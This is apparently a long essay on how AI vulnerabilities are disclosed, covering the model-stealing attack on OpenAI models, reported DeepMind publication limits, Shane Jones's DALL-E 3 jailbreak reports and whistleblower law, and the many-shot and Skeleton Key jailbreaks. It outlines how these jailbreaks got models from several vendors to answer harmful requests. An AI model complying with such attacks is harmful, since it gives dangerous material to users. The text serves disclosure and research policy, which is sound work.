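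This time the team told more companies. According to the accompanying blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the team notified every service it knew to be vulnerable in December 2023, along with several popular services that were not, in case a variant of the attack worked on them. Google changed its service after a 90-day period, OpenAI changed its own on 3 March 2024, and the team published that month. Both companies restricted a combination of settings the attack relied on, which made the attack much more expensive but still possible. Anthropic was not vulnerable because it had never offered one of those settings.

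Google's employees had known since October that the attack would work, so Google could have started on a fix two months before OpenAI learned of the attack. If Google did start early, it gained little, because the two companies' fixes came close together.

The researchers got OpenAI's permission before attacking its models. They tested five, and said these were the only production models for which they could get permission in advance. Most of the team worked for Google, but nobody had cleared them to attack Google's models. Carlini and colleagues did not explain whether Google refused, took too long or never received a request. They disclosed in the abstract that Google's PaLM 2 had the same weakness. But the published results list five successful attacks on OpenAI's models and none on Google's, so a reader who skips to the results will get a lopsided picture.

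At OpenAI's request, the researchers withheld the measurement they had recovered from its GPT-3.5 models, which were still in use. They published the figures for three older models because OpenAI had already retired them. They deleted all the data from the attack, and OpenAI confirmed that the withheld figure was correct. Having the vendor confirm a withheld result lets researchers prove an attack without publishing the secret, and it could suit jailbreaks as well. It works only if the vendor is willing to admit publicly that the attack succeeded.

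After deleting the data, the researchers still knew the number, which OpenAI thought worth keeping secret. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind, and they described no barrier between themselves and the colleagues who build Google's models. OpenAI evidently accepted the risk that the number would reach those colleagues. It may have helped that one of the fourteen authors, Eric Wallace, worked at OpenAI. He could check the claims against the company's records, and he gave it a voice in a paper about its own flaw.

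Carlini and colleagues pointed to concurrent work by another group that had found the same weakness, and argued that the flaw existed whether or not they reported it. In both studies, outsiders had independently found the weakness by the time the paper appeared. Two studies are not many, but they fit Project Zero's claim that attackers often rediscover flaws, and they count against an employer keeping such findings secret.

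### The paper that DeepMind reportedly stopped

On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its staff to publish. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Another summary, *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), describes a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals. *Shifting Tides* (Berkowitz, 2025) reports that the embargo applied to "strategic" papers about generative AI. This kind of embargo delays publication to keep useful ideas from competitors and has little to do with fixing flaws.

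The scientists described blocked papers, one that compared Google's Gemini model unfavourably with OpenAI's GPT-4 and another that revealed vulnerabilities in ChatGPT. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, management stopped work like the ChatGPT paper to avoid seeming "hostile".

A person close to DeepMind replied that the company handles vulnerabilities under a responsible disclosure policy. By that account, papers about rivals' flaws are delayed but still published, as the 2023 study was. This is hard to reconcile with the scientists' story, and outsiders cannot settle the matter because the published summaries do not identify the paper. Both accounts could be partly right. Google could report a flaw to OpenAI, wait for the fix and then never release the paper from internal review. ChatGPT's users would be safer, but nobody outside the two companies would learn of the flaw.

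The scientists spoke anonymously and had their own reasons to be annoyed. One told the newspaper that being unable to publish is "a career killer", so researchers have an interest in publishing that is unrelated to public safety. Some of the blocked papers may also have been weak. Still, ITdaily reports that DeepMind acknowledged to the newspaper that its policy had changed, while insisting that it still shared a lot of research. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* also mentions the suppression of both results unflattering to Google and findings about weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

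If the story about the ChatGPT paper is right, OpenAI's competitor preferred silence about a flaw in ChatGPT, although rivals are usually suspected of exaggerating each other's flaws. It may have wanted to avoid a public fight with OpenAI. In 2010 Microsoft turned one engineer's post about Windows into a dispute with Google, and headlines about the 2023 study credited the attack on ChatGPT to Google's researchers. OpenAI's staff can also attack Gemini. Each company might hold back in the hope that the other will do the same, even without an agreement, and customers of both would then know less about what they were buying.

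### Carlini's reasons for leaving

Four weeks before the newspaper's report, Carlini had announced that he was leaving after seven years. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote that he no longer believed DeepMind's leadership supported the kind of security and privacy research he liked to do. He believed that research on flaws in machine learning should be open by default, and that papers should report what is true without promotional gloss or legalistic hedging. He wrote that the leadership did not share these beliefs, and that getting papers approved had become considerably harder as a result. He exempted his colleagues and immediate managers from the criticism.

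He gave no specifics, because he saw no compelling public interest in writing about his internal complaints. That judgement is debatable, since the public has some interest in knowing whether Google stops research on the safety of widely used products. The lack of detail also limits what his post can prove. He did not mention ChatGPT or any particular blocked paper, and nothing shows that he wrote the one in the newspaper's report. But he did support, under his own name, the general claim that approval had become harder to get.

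Carlini was moving to Anthropic, initially for a year. Anthropic competes with both Google and OpenAI, so in explaining the move he had a reason to make his old employer look worse and his new one better. He was franker about this than most people would be, and raised the obvious objection that he was leaving one large company for another. He also wrote that he did not completely trust Anthropic, and that he had received assurances about his freedom to work that others might not get.

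He said he had managed to write his papers at DeepMind only because he was willing to "force my way through", regardless of the rules. A well-known researcher can do that, and can resign if it stops working, but a junior colleague who needs the job to keep a visa or pay a mortgage is more likely to drop the paper. What a company publishes about flaws in AI models may therefore depend partly on which of its employees can risk a conflict with their employer.

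### Papers that readers never see

A declaration of interest covers only the paper it appears in, so readers can't learn from it about work that the employer kept from publication.

The effect can be large even if every published paper is honest. For example, a developer's staff might carry out ten studies of its own model and ten of a rival's, and find a serious flaw in half of each. If the developer then blocks four of the five papers that report flaws in its own model, readers will see flaws in five of the ten studies of the rival's model but in only one of the six published studies of the developer's. The rival's flaw rate will look three times as high, although the two models did equally well. Every paper names the authors' employer, and a reader who checks each one for bias will find nothing wrong with it.

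DeepMind has reportedly stopped bad news about both Gemini and ChatGPT from coming out, and nobody outside the company knows how much of either. Readers therefore can't correct for what is missing, as they roughly could if they knew that a company suppressed only bad news about itself. According to *Shifting Tides*, DeepMind has also defended its new process as a help to researchers, who waste less effort because they learn early what they will be able to publish. That is probably true, but this early notice also makes suppression even harder to detect. A researcher who hears at the outset that a study of a rival's flaws will never get approval may not begin it, so there is no blocked paper to complain about.

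Other developers' practices are not much clearer from the outside. According to Carlini, Anthropic publishes its safety work as research because it thinks safety should not be a competitive advantage, but keeps its work on models and products private. He based this on more than twenty hours of conversations before he joined, which are good evidence of what people there believed but not of a written rule. His account also leaves unclear whether Anthropic would treat an embarrassing flaw in a competitor's model as publishable safety research or as private product work. OpenAI's outbound disclosure policy does not cover research papers, so an OpenAI researcher who had reported a flaw in Gemini correctly could still need separate approval to write about it. Neither approach requires the company to reveal that it has stopped a paper.

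A partial remedy would be to announce that a report exists, as Project Zero does for ordinary software. If DeepMind did this for AI models, including its own, people would at least ask questions when a report about ChatGPT was followed by a year of silence. The announcements would not reveal studies that managers had discouraged before they began.

Co-authors from outside the company also give an employer less reason to try to stop a paper. Three of the 2023 study's ten authors had no affiliation with Google. If Google had tried to stop the paper, they could have told OpenAI or published something themselves, unless a contract forbade it. But outside researchers sometimes join AI companies soon afterward. By the time of the 2024 paper, A. Feder Cooper had moved from Cornell to Google DeepMind and Wallace from Berkeley to OpenAI. Of the three, only Florian Tramèr, at ETH Zurich, still listed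 a university.

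## A Microsoft engineer and the DALL-E 3 image generator, 2023 to 2024

Unlike the DeepMind researchers, Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, criticized a product that his own employer sold. His job involved AI products for the company's retail customers, according to The Durango Herald, but he did not work on its image generator, Copilot Designer. He tested that tool in his spare time, along with DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model behind it. Between December 2023 and March 2024, he took his findings to Microsoft, OpenAI and the public, and later to politicians, a federal regulator and Microsoft's board.

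### Two weeks in December

On 1 December 2023 Jones told his managers that he had found a jailbreak that got DALL-E 3 to produce violent images its filters should have blocked. They told him to report it through Microsoft's internal security incident system as well. The security team replied the same day and then closed the case. According to the text he gave GeekWire, the team wrote that it watched for threats to Microsoft's network and user accounts, that his report did not seem to affect either, and that he should send feedback through OpenAI's website.

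Jones sent OpenAI the details on 9 December and heard nothing. On the morning of 14 December he posted an open letter to OpenAI's board on LinkedIn, asking it to suspend DALL-E 3. He named Microsoft as his employer in the letter and said the opinions were his own. He promptly told Microsoft about it, partly because the company had an observer on OpenAI's board. In *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, a later letter to Microsoft's board, Jones (2024) writes that his manager told him the legal department demanded that he delete the post at once, without waiting for an email explaining why. He deleted it, and by his account he never received the explanation.

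The company statements that GeekWire published do not mention this demand, so the public has only Jones's account of it. Microsoft may have had a legitimate reason, since Jones himself said the flaw was still open, and Microsoft, which had an observer on OpenAI's board, might well not have wanted an employee to lobby that board in public. Jones suspected that Microsoft just wanted to avoid bad press. He never learned whether anyone had passed his letter on.

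As in 2010, Microsoft treated an employee's private research as company business, although Jones had been much more careful than Tavis Ormandy. Both men went public five days after telling the vendor, but Ormandy published working attack code, while Jones's post did not explain the technique or describe any particular image.

### The companies' denials

In late January 2024, sexually explicit fake images of the singer Taylor Swift spread online. The news site 404 Media traced them to a Telegram group whose members often used a Microsoft image tool, among others. On 30 January, Jones wrote to two US senators, a member of the House of Representatives and the attorney general of Washington state. He called the images an example of the abuse he had warned about, but he did not claim that anyone had used his jailbreak to make them.

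Microsoft then told GeekWire that it had investigated and that Jones's techniques "did not bypass our safety filters" in any of its image tools. OpenAI said it had investigated his report immediately and reached the same conclusion about its own systems. Jones had not heard from either company's investigators, but both statements could still be true, because a vendor can test a report without replying to the person who sent it.

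The denials are harder to reconcile with what Jones said he had seen. The two sides may have meant different things by a bypass. Jones wrote that he had got past "some of the content filtering safeguards", and OpenAI said that it also filters every finished image before showing it to the user. A trick could get past an early filter and produce a disturbing image that the last filter let through because the image broke no written rule. The companies may also have run their tests after some other change had closed the gap, though neither said so.

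Nobody outside the companies could settle whether the flaw existed, because Jones had not published the technique and the companies did not publish their tests. Withholding it was the right choice for users' safety, but it let the vendors have the last word. The DeepMind researchers avoided this problem in their 2024 study because OpenAI agreed to confirm the figure they withheld. Jones had no such agreement. An independent laboratory that could test the jailbreak in confidence would have helped him more than another open letter.

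### Which company should fix it?

Microsoft's security team sent Jones to OpenAI because the flaw did not threaten Microsoft's network. After GeekWire published its first story, Microsoft added that Jones's report "concerned an OpenAI product" and that a senior product leader at the company had passed his feedback to OpenAI. But Microsoft was selling a tool built on that product, and its customers had no reason to know which company had made which part.

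The two companies had also put different safeguards around the same model. Jones told the Associated Press that the "core issue" lay in DALL-E 3, but that people who made images through OpenAI's ChatGPT would not get the same harmful results (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*). If he was right, Microsoft could have fixed much of the problem without waiting for OpenAI to retrain the model.

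Reports also failed to reach the right people inside Microsoft. Jones told the board that the company's Office of Responsible AI received reports at an email address that went to five employees, and that the office issued no tracking numbers. A senior leader for Copilot Designer told him that the office did not forward reports to the product team. Under Microsoft's 2010 rule on flaws that staff find in their own time, a central team would have contacted OpenAI for him. Instead, the security team treated his finding as customer feedback and left him to send it to OpenAI himself.

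An employee whose company sells a partner's model should therefore report a flaw to both companies at the same time, and tell each that the other has the report. Trying the same input on both companies' products also helps. If only one product fails, that company's own safeguards are probably at fault, and it cannot easily refer the tester elsewhere. Neither step removes the employer's conflict of interest. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and was advertising Copilot Designer heavily, so it had reasons to prefer that neither company be held responsible for the flaw.

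### Harmful images from harmless requests

By March, Jones's main complaint, rather than the jailbreak, was that Copilot Designer also produced harmful images when the user asked for nothing harmful. For example, a request for a picture of a car accident sometimes produced an image of a sexualised woman. This is not a jailbreak under the definition used here, because the user is not trying to get past any safeguard.

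An embargo on a jailbreak protects the public from people who would use it. But when ordinary users, including children, can come across the images by accident, a public warning lets parents act the same day, and withholding it mainly protects the vendor.

On 14 February Jones posted on an internal Microsoft channel, asking the company to withdraw Copilot Designer while it fixed the problems. The post received more than 70,000 views. On 6 March he wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law. By then he had suggested a less drastic alternative, adding warnings and raising the Android app's age rating from "E for Everyone" to 17 and over. He said Microsoft had refused that as well, while running a Super Bowl advertisement for Copilot with the line "Anyone. Anywhere. Any device." He also asked the board to investigate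 the legal department's demand and the company's procedures for reporting AI problems.

Jones sometimes used strong language, but his demands became more modest over time and his claims were easy to check. According to Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator*, CNBC used the standard version of the tool to reproduce almost every scenario he described.

### Who saw which evidence

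Jones gave different people different amounts of evidence. The table is based on his letters, the dates he gave GeekWire, and CNN's report that he posted the FTC letter on LinkedIn.

| Date | Recipient | What Jones provided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December | Microsoft's managers and security team | A report of the jailbreak |
| 9 December | OpenAI, through its website | Details of the jailbreak |
| 14 December | The public and OpenAI's board | A statement that the flaw existed and allowed violent images |
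| 30 January | Legislators and the state attorney general | The same account, the deleted letter and a complaint about its removal |
| February | Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee | Documents and other materials |
| 14 February | Microsoft employees | Written descriptions of images, with some of the requests that produced them |
| 6 March | Microsoft's board | A link to an archive of more than 200 images |
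| 6 March | The FTC and the public | One image type described in words, and a list of other harmful categories |

It made sense to show the images to Microsoft's directors and only describe them to the public. The directors could order changes to the product and needed to see how bad the images were. A written description gave the public enough information to decide whether to let a child use the product. Posting the archive would have circulated the pictures that the engineer wanted Microsoft to stop producing.

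The engineer's public letter to the FTC included one of the prompts, and he gave journalists several others. Disclosing a jailbreak this way would have been a serious step, but these were everyday phrases that users were already typing. CNBC could use them to check his claims without relying on his archive.

The evidence was weaker on how often the tool produced harmful images. Two hundred images prove that it could, but Jones did not state in the letters how many requests he made to get them. He wrote that the tool had a "tendency" to add sexualised women and that it "routinely" produced alarming images on one subject. With a count, such as the number of harmful images in 1,000 ordinary requests, the board and the FTC could have judged the risk to a typical customer much better. Microsoft could also have repeated the count after a fix to measure its effect.

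### What changed afterwards

Microsoft changed the tool within two days of the March letters. The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024) reported on 8 March that the tool now blocked several of the phrases Jones had named, would not generate images of teenagers with assault rifles, and warned users that repeated violations could lead to a ban. It still generated images of violent car crashes, and copyright problems remained. Stuff (2024), a South African technology site, quoted Microsoft's statement to CNBC that it was continuously monitoring and adding controls.

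Jones had spent three months reporting internally, so the speed of these changes suggests that publicity influenced Microsoft more than his reports did. But Microsoft had also tightened its safeguards after the Taylor Swift images in January, when it was already under a lot of pressure. Blocking the phrases reported in the news fixes those examples without changing the model that produced the images.

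The FTC confirmed receiving his letter but did not comment further. *Shane Jones*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a group that supports insiders at AI companies, found no public information on whether the FTC or the board had acted on his requests. Microsoft never withdrew the product. When AIWI wrote its account, Jones still worked at Microsoft and tested AI products in his spare time. OpenAI eventually met with him about his concerns and later publicly thanked him for reporting a different flaw, which let users obtain images that its safeguards would normally refuse.

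### Disclosure and whistleblowing

When GeekWire asked Jones whether he considered himself a whistleblower, he said yes. But in early December he was doing ordinary coordinated disclosure, where the useful evidence was the input that triggered the flaw. A whistleblower reports what an organisation has done, or a danger it is failing to deal with, to someone who can hold it to account, so the useful evidence is what the organisation knew, when it knew it, and what it did next.

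His January letter crossed that line, because he complained that Microsoft had known of the flaws and silenced him. The letters of 6 March were mostly about Microsoft's conduct, especially its marketing of a product he said it knew was unsafe for children. The December post is harder to classify. In it he asked a vendor to act on a flaw, as in a disclosure, but he bypassed the people who handle such reports and put public pressure on the board.

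A regulator investigating false advertising seldom needs a working jailbreak, so the tester can usually leave it out of the complaint. But whistleblowing tends to draw on information that an outsider could not have obtained. For example, Engadget reported that Jones told CNBC the Copilot team received more than 1,000 complaints a day and lacked the staff to investigate them all. An employer has a much stronger claim that this information is confidential than it has for the images, which anyone with an account could have found.

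Employees who test their own employer's product have advantages that no outsider gets. Jones could meet the product's senior managers and address thousands of colleagues. But he also depended on Microsoft for his salary, and his manager could get a public letter taken down on the day it appeared. If Microsoft had fired him, he would have needed to qualify as a whistleblower under the law, because following good disclosure practice gives a researcher no special protection from an employer.

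### Would SB 53 protect him?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees of AI developers who report dangers. Jones's dispute arose in Washington state, where Microsoft has its headquarters, so a California law would probably not have helped him.

The engineer would first have to work for a "frontier developer", which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines as a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. If Microsoft met that test, the whistleblower rules could still cover its sale of a partner's model, because they apply to a frontier developer's use or deployment of any "foundation model", whoever built it. A foundation model is one trained on broad data and adaptable to many different tasks, and it is debatable whether an image generator is adaptable enough to count.

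Jones's job would be a bigger obstacle. SB 53 protects a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Jones worked on retail products and described his testing as "personal". CNN reported that he worked on testing the company's products for weaknesses, which would bring him closer to the definition, but his own letters do not support that account. SB 53 is therefore least useful to employees who find flaws while testing products on their own time, because that testing is not part of their job. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing who qualifies.

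SB 53 would not protect even a covered employee who reported this type of harm. The reported danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. Sexualised and violent pictures fit none of these categories, regardless of how many children see them. An employee can also report that the developer has broken SB 53, but the law's ban on misleading statements covers only catastrophic risk and the company's safety framework, so an advertisement calling an image tool suitable for everyone would not normally violate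 it.

SB 53 also protects only reports made to certain recipients, namely California's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. Jones's letter to the FTC and his first report to his managers would have met this requirement. His report to OpenAI and his LinkedIn post would not have, even if they had concerned a biological weapon. An employee who follows good disclosure practice by warning the partner that built the model may therefore have less protection than one who tells only a manager.

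The law is fairly strong for those it covers. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. This matters because outsiders can rarely tell why someone lost a job. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior OpenAI safety executive whom the company dismissed within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a colleague, which she denies. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates, which is roughly what Jones found missing at Microsoft.

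### Other American laws

The engineer might have more protection under California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which SB 53 leaves in place. Section 1102.5 covers employees in every job and industry, but only if they have reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a violation of the law. It doesn't protect contractors, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out, although AI companies often hire them to test their models by attacking them.

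Under this law, the wording of a report could decide the case. An engineer who wrote that the images might disturb children would have described a danger but no offence, while one who wrote that Microsoft was deceiving customers by knowingly advertising an unsafe tool as safe would have a plausible claim under consumer protection law. Jones's letter to the FTC contained the facts for the second argument, but in it he asked the agency to educate the public and did not allege that Microsoft had broken any particular law. An employee in his position should see a lawyer before writing to a regulator. AIWI knows of no legal support he received.

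*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) notes that California's SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's general whistleblower law already protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no one has broken a law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would apply a similar standard nationwide and also cover dangers to national security. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, including for contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Jones could have argued that harm to children's mental health met this standard, though a court might have found his evidence too general to be "specific".

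The proposals were still pending when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August 2026. The state laws may not last. In September, Stan (2026) described a Senate draft that would override state AI laws in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

### Would EU law protect him?

The EU's Whistleblowing Directive of 2019 protects many more people, including employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former staff, whatever their duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has explicitly covered violations of the EU's AI Act. According to a guide by Koivula and Koch, a whistleblower needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and shows a breach, and the employer must prove that any later punishment was unrelated to the report. The working relationship must fall under EU law, so Jones, who worked in Washington state, would not have qualified, but an engineer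 in Microsoft's Dublin office could.

That engineer would still have to point to a breach of EU law, and the AI Act gives little basis for alleging one over most of Jones's images. An important exception is the ban, added to the Act in July 2026, on AI tools that produce sexually explicit material without the consent of the person shown, or material depicting child sexual abuse. McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up* gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for compliance. An employee who now found that a company's tool made images like those of Taylor Swift would have strong reason to think the Act applied. A violent picture, or an unwanted one of an imaginary woman in underwear, would be a much weaker case. The complaint about marketing might fit better under consumer protection, which the Directive covered before it was extended to the AI Act.

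The Directive also lets people report inside the company, to a public authority, or both at once. For some AI Act breaches, the authorities include the EU's AI Office. Protection for going public is narrower. It usually requires an earlier report that nobody has dealt with properly within three months, unless there is an imminent danger to the public or good reason to fear retaliation or collusion. Jones posted his open letter only 13 days after his first report. He might have argued that closing the case the same day was no investigation, but this would have been risky. His public letter of 6 March, 96 days after that report, would have been much safer. Countries have written these rules into national law differently, so the same post could be protected in one country and not in another.

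The Directive protects people who acquired their information in a professional context, so it may not cover an engineer who finds a flaw at home, in their own time, through an ordinary customer account. It is much more likely to cover what the engineer then learns at work, such as that managers have read the report and decided to keep advertising the product. An engineer who jailbreaks a rival's model at home usually has no such inside knowledge of the vendor, and so has little prospect of whistleblower protection if the employer objects.

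## Publishing attacks that work on several companies' models

Shane Jones publicly criticised his employer's product against its wishes. In the same year, Anthropic and Microsoft each chose to publish a jailbreak that worked on several companies' models. A company that publishes such an attack has to warn several vendors, most of them rivals, and convince readers that the attack works, preferably without printing the dangerous text that would prove it.

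### Two announcements in 2024

Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) described a jailbreak that got models to give harmful answers that their safety training should have prevented. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) reported the experiments behind it in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*. Microsoft's *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* described a universal jailbreak that got models to answer direct requests on subjects from explosives to self-harm. The table compares what the two companies disclosed. The date of Microsoft's post comes from Digital Watch's *Microsoft details threat from new AI jailbreaking method*.

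| | Many-shot jailbreaking | Skeleton Key |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 2 April 2024 | 26 June 2024 |
| Models it worked on | Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2, Mistral 7B | Llama 3, Gemini Pro, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude 3 Opus, Command R Plus |
| The company's own models | Yes, Claude 2.0 in most experiments | None listed |
| Warned in advance | Other AI developers and some academics, without names or dates | The affected vendors, without dates |
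| Fixed before publication | Unspecified "mitigations" on Anthropic's systems | Filters for models that Microsoft manages on its Azure cloud, and updates to its Copilot assistants |
| Interest declared | The authors' employers and what most of them did | No separate statement |

Microsoft's post was partly an advertisement. After describing the attack, Microsoft recommended its own filters, monitoring service and security software to customers who build on Azure. An alarming jailbreak helps sell such products, whichever company's model it breaks. Most readers would notice the sales pitch, but Microsoft did not disclose a commercial interest in the findings.

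### Warning several vendors at once

The simplest fair arrangement is to tell every affected vendor on the same day. If Anthropic had told OpenAI in January and Meta in March, OpenAI would have had two extra months to work on a fix. But telling more vendors makes a leak more likely, and each vendor learns that its competitors have the same weakness.

Anthropic described the attack to several other developers at a meeting, where it also presented the defences it had tried, so they did not have to start from nothing. It wrote that it wanted developers and researchers to share such attacks openly. Unlike the Google DeepMind team that attacked ChatGPT, neither company published the dates of its warnings, so outsiders can't tell how much notice the other vendors had.

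Microsoft's timing is also unclear because it had already described the attack briefly, under the name Master Key, in a talk at its Build conference. Microsoft wrote that it had informed the vendors before publication, but did not specify whether it meant before the talk or only before the blog post.

Neither company reported whether the other vendors had fixed their models. Microsoft's 2011 practice of waiting for every known vendor's fix would be difficult to follow here, because anyone can download models such as Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, and a vendor cannot fix the copies people already have.

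A common deadline is more practical. The finder could then publish the date each vendor received the warning and, once it is safe, the date of each fix. Naming a vendor that has not fixed its model would put pressure on it, but would also tell attackers which model is still vulnerable. The finder could reasonably leave that name out for a few more weeks, as long as the delay has a limit.

Anthropic gave four reasons for publishing: it hoped more researchers would work on a fix, it had already shared the details in confidence, the attack was simple enough for others to find soon, and current models did not yet pose truly catastrophic risks. The argument that others would soon find the attack is persuasive, because other researchers had already studied weaker versions. Publishing to get more help is also reasonable, although in coordinated disclosure the fix usually comes first. Anil and colleagues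 had found that further safety training made the attack harder but did not stop it, so a complete fix might have taken years.

The argument about catastrophic risk will not hold indefinitely, since Anthropic itself expected that future models might be dangerous enough to make publishing the wrong choice. Publishing was also fairly low-risk in 2024 because the basic attack did not work in consumer apps such as ChatGPT and needed the kind of access sold to software developers.

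### Testing one's own product

If a company attacks only its rivals' models, readers may suspect that it wants to embarrass those rivals. Anthropic largely avoided this suspicion. Its staff and their co-authors ran most of their experiments on Claude 2.0, so most of the embarrassing results concern Anthropic's own product. On a test of whether models would express psychopathic attitudes, all five models did so close to 100% of the time once the attack was strong enough, so Anthropic could not have used that result to claim that Claude was safer. Anil and colleagues disclosed that three researchers from outside Anthropic had run the experiments on OpenAI's, Meta's and Mistral's models.

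They explained why Google's models were missing as well. Google did not provide the probability readings that one of their charts required. This explanation is more than the DeepMind team gave in 2023 when it left out Google's models, but it is incomplete. The paper also reports how often each model gave a harmful answer, and the researchers could presumably have measured that for Google's models without the readings.

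Microsoft's list is harder to interpret because it includes only models that failed, and Microsoft built none of them. Readers cannot tell whether Microsoft tested a model of its own that resisted the attack or tested none of its own. The updates to Copilot suggest that Microsoft's products were exposed, but it did not publish results for them. The only model that Microsoft described as resistant was GPT-4, made by OpenAI, a company it had invested in. Even GPT-4 failed when the attack came through a route that most apps do not open to users. Two other OpenAI models are on the list, so Microsoft did not simply protect its partner.

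Even a company that tests its own product thoroughly has an advantage over its rivals, because it learns of the flaw first. It can repair its own product before warning anyone and publish when the fix is ready. Both companies had some protection in place by the time they published. Customers who read that an attack works on many models and that the company reporting it has already acted may well conclude that this company's product is now the safest. Neither publication contains evidence for that conclusion, because neither company tested its rivals' fixes.

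The fixes were also less certain than they sounded. Anthropic reported that one technique had cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% in one case. In the paper, this figure applies to requests involving deception, and another defence lowered the rate only to 54%. The researchers had not yet measured how much the better defence would interfere with ordinary use. Anthropic did not say which defences it had installed, so the 2% figure may not apply to the product customers were using.

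The employer also chooses when to publish. Anthropic had introduced its Claude 3 models by April 2024, so the Claude model that did badly in the paper was already an old one. The version of GPT-4 in the study dated from November 2023, so the comparison was not obviously unfair to OpenAI, and there is no evidence that either company timed its announcement to hurt a competitor. An employer could remove most of the advantage of choosing the date by telling its own product team and the other vendors on the same day, and setting the publication date then.

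### How much of the output to print

The developers also had to decide how much harmful text to show. Researchers can limit the damage in five main ways and can combine them.

Researchers can demonstrate the attack with a request that the model should refuse but that would do little harm if it complied. In one experiment, Anil and colleagues tried to make Claude insult people who had asked polite questions about guitars or Cantonese opera. Readers learn nothing dangerous from such a test, but they also can't tell whether the attack works on the subjects that matter most, such as weapons, which a developer may guard much more carefully. Anil and colleagues therefore tested serious requests too. Microsoft's screenshot shows a model first refusing to explain how to make a petrol bomb and then complying. That request is only a partial stand-in, because the instructions are still dangerous, though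 easy to find elsewhere.

Cutting an answer short or blacking out parts of it keeps readers from getting complete instructions, while still showing that the model started to comply. However, readers can't check whether the missing part was correct or whether the model soon drifted into nonsense. Blacking out a few words gives a better idea of the whole answer than printing only its opening, but an expert may be able to fill the gaps, much as a reader could trace redacted personal data in ChatGPT's outputs. Anil and colleagues printed several shortened answers and replaced swear words with asterisks. Those answers came from an internal model without safety training that had helped to prepare the experiments, so they illustrate what the researchers considered harmful but don't prove that any product on sale had produced it. Anthropic also left full answers out of a diagram in its blog post,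 but gave lack of space as the reason.

Describing the output without quoting it reveals even less. An author might report only that the model produced a ten-step procedure with quantities. Nobody can then copy the answer or reconstruct it from the text around redacted passages, but readers have to accept the author's judgement of it. Microsoft relied heavily on description when it wrote that all the affected models had complied fully in every category it tested. Its staff may have been right, but a security engineer may count an answer as full compliance when a chemist would find it useless.

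Success rates show how often an attack works, which a single example cannot, and they can be published without any of the harmful text. But a rate alone doesn't show what counted as a success. A vague paragraph from an encyclopedia might count the same as a working recipe. The many-shot paper gives some success rates, but most of its results are the probabilities that a model assigned to particular harmful answers. Microsoft published no success rates, so its readers know that the attack worked on seven models but not how many attempts it took.

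Finally, researchers can give the full material to vetted readers, such as a government laboratory or an independent expert who agrees to keep it confidential. This keeps the material from the public while letting an outsider check all of it. Other readers can't repeat the check, so they have to trust whoever did it. Vetting is also awkward when the best-qualified people work for competitors. Anthropic gave academics and rival developers details of the attack in confidence, and Microsoft shared its research with vendors, but neither company said whether the recipients saw the harmful outputs.

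Hiding the outputs achieves little if the attack is public. Both companies explained their methods well enough for a competent reader to repeat them, and Microsoft added Skeleton Key to PyRIT, its toolkit for testing AI systems. Anyone who used the attack on an unfixed model could then produce the missing text, so redaction mainly kept it from casual readers. Careful redaction matters much more when researchers keep the jailbreak secret, because the outputs may then be the most dangerous thing left to publish.

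### Proving an 80% success rate

Suppose a company has trained a cooking chatbot never to explain how to make pancakes. Researchers claim their jailbreak gets a pancake recipe out of it 80% of the time, and they want readers to believe this without learning the recipe.

An attack's success rate is of little use without the number of requests tested. Four successes in five requests and 160 in 200 both give a rate of 80%. But a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 38% to 96% with five requests, and from about 74% to 85% with 200.

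Readers also need to know how many attempts the researchers allowed for each request. If the jailbreak works on 28% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.72⁵, or about 81%. Researchers who count a request as a success when any of five attempts works could therefore report a rate of about 80% for an attack that usually fails. It is just as important to know the rate without the jailbreak, because a chatbot that already answers 60% of pancake questions when asked directly was not well protected before the attack.

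A convincing report could fit into a short list:

- The researchers wrote 200 pancake questions before the test and tried each one once.
- The chatbot answered 6 of them without the jailbreak and 160 with it.
- An answer counted as a success only if it gave the ingredients, the quantities and a workable method.
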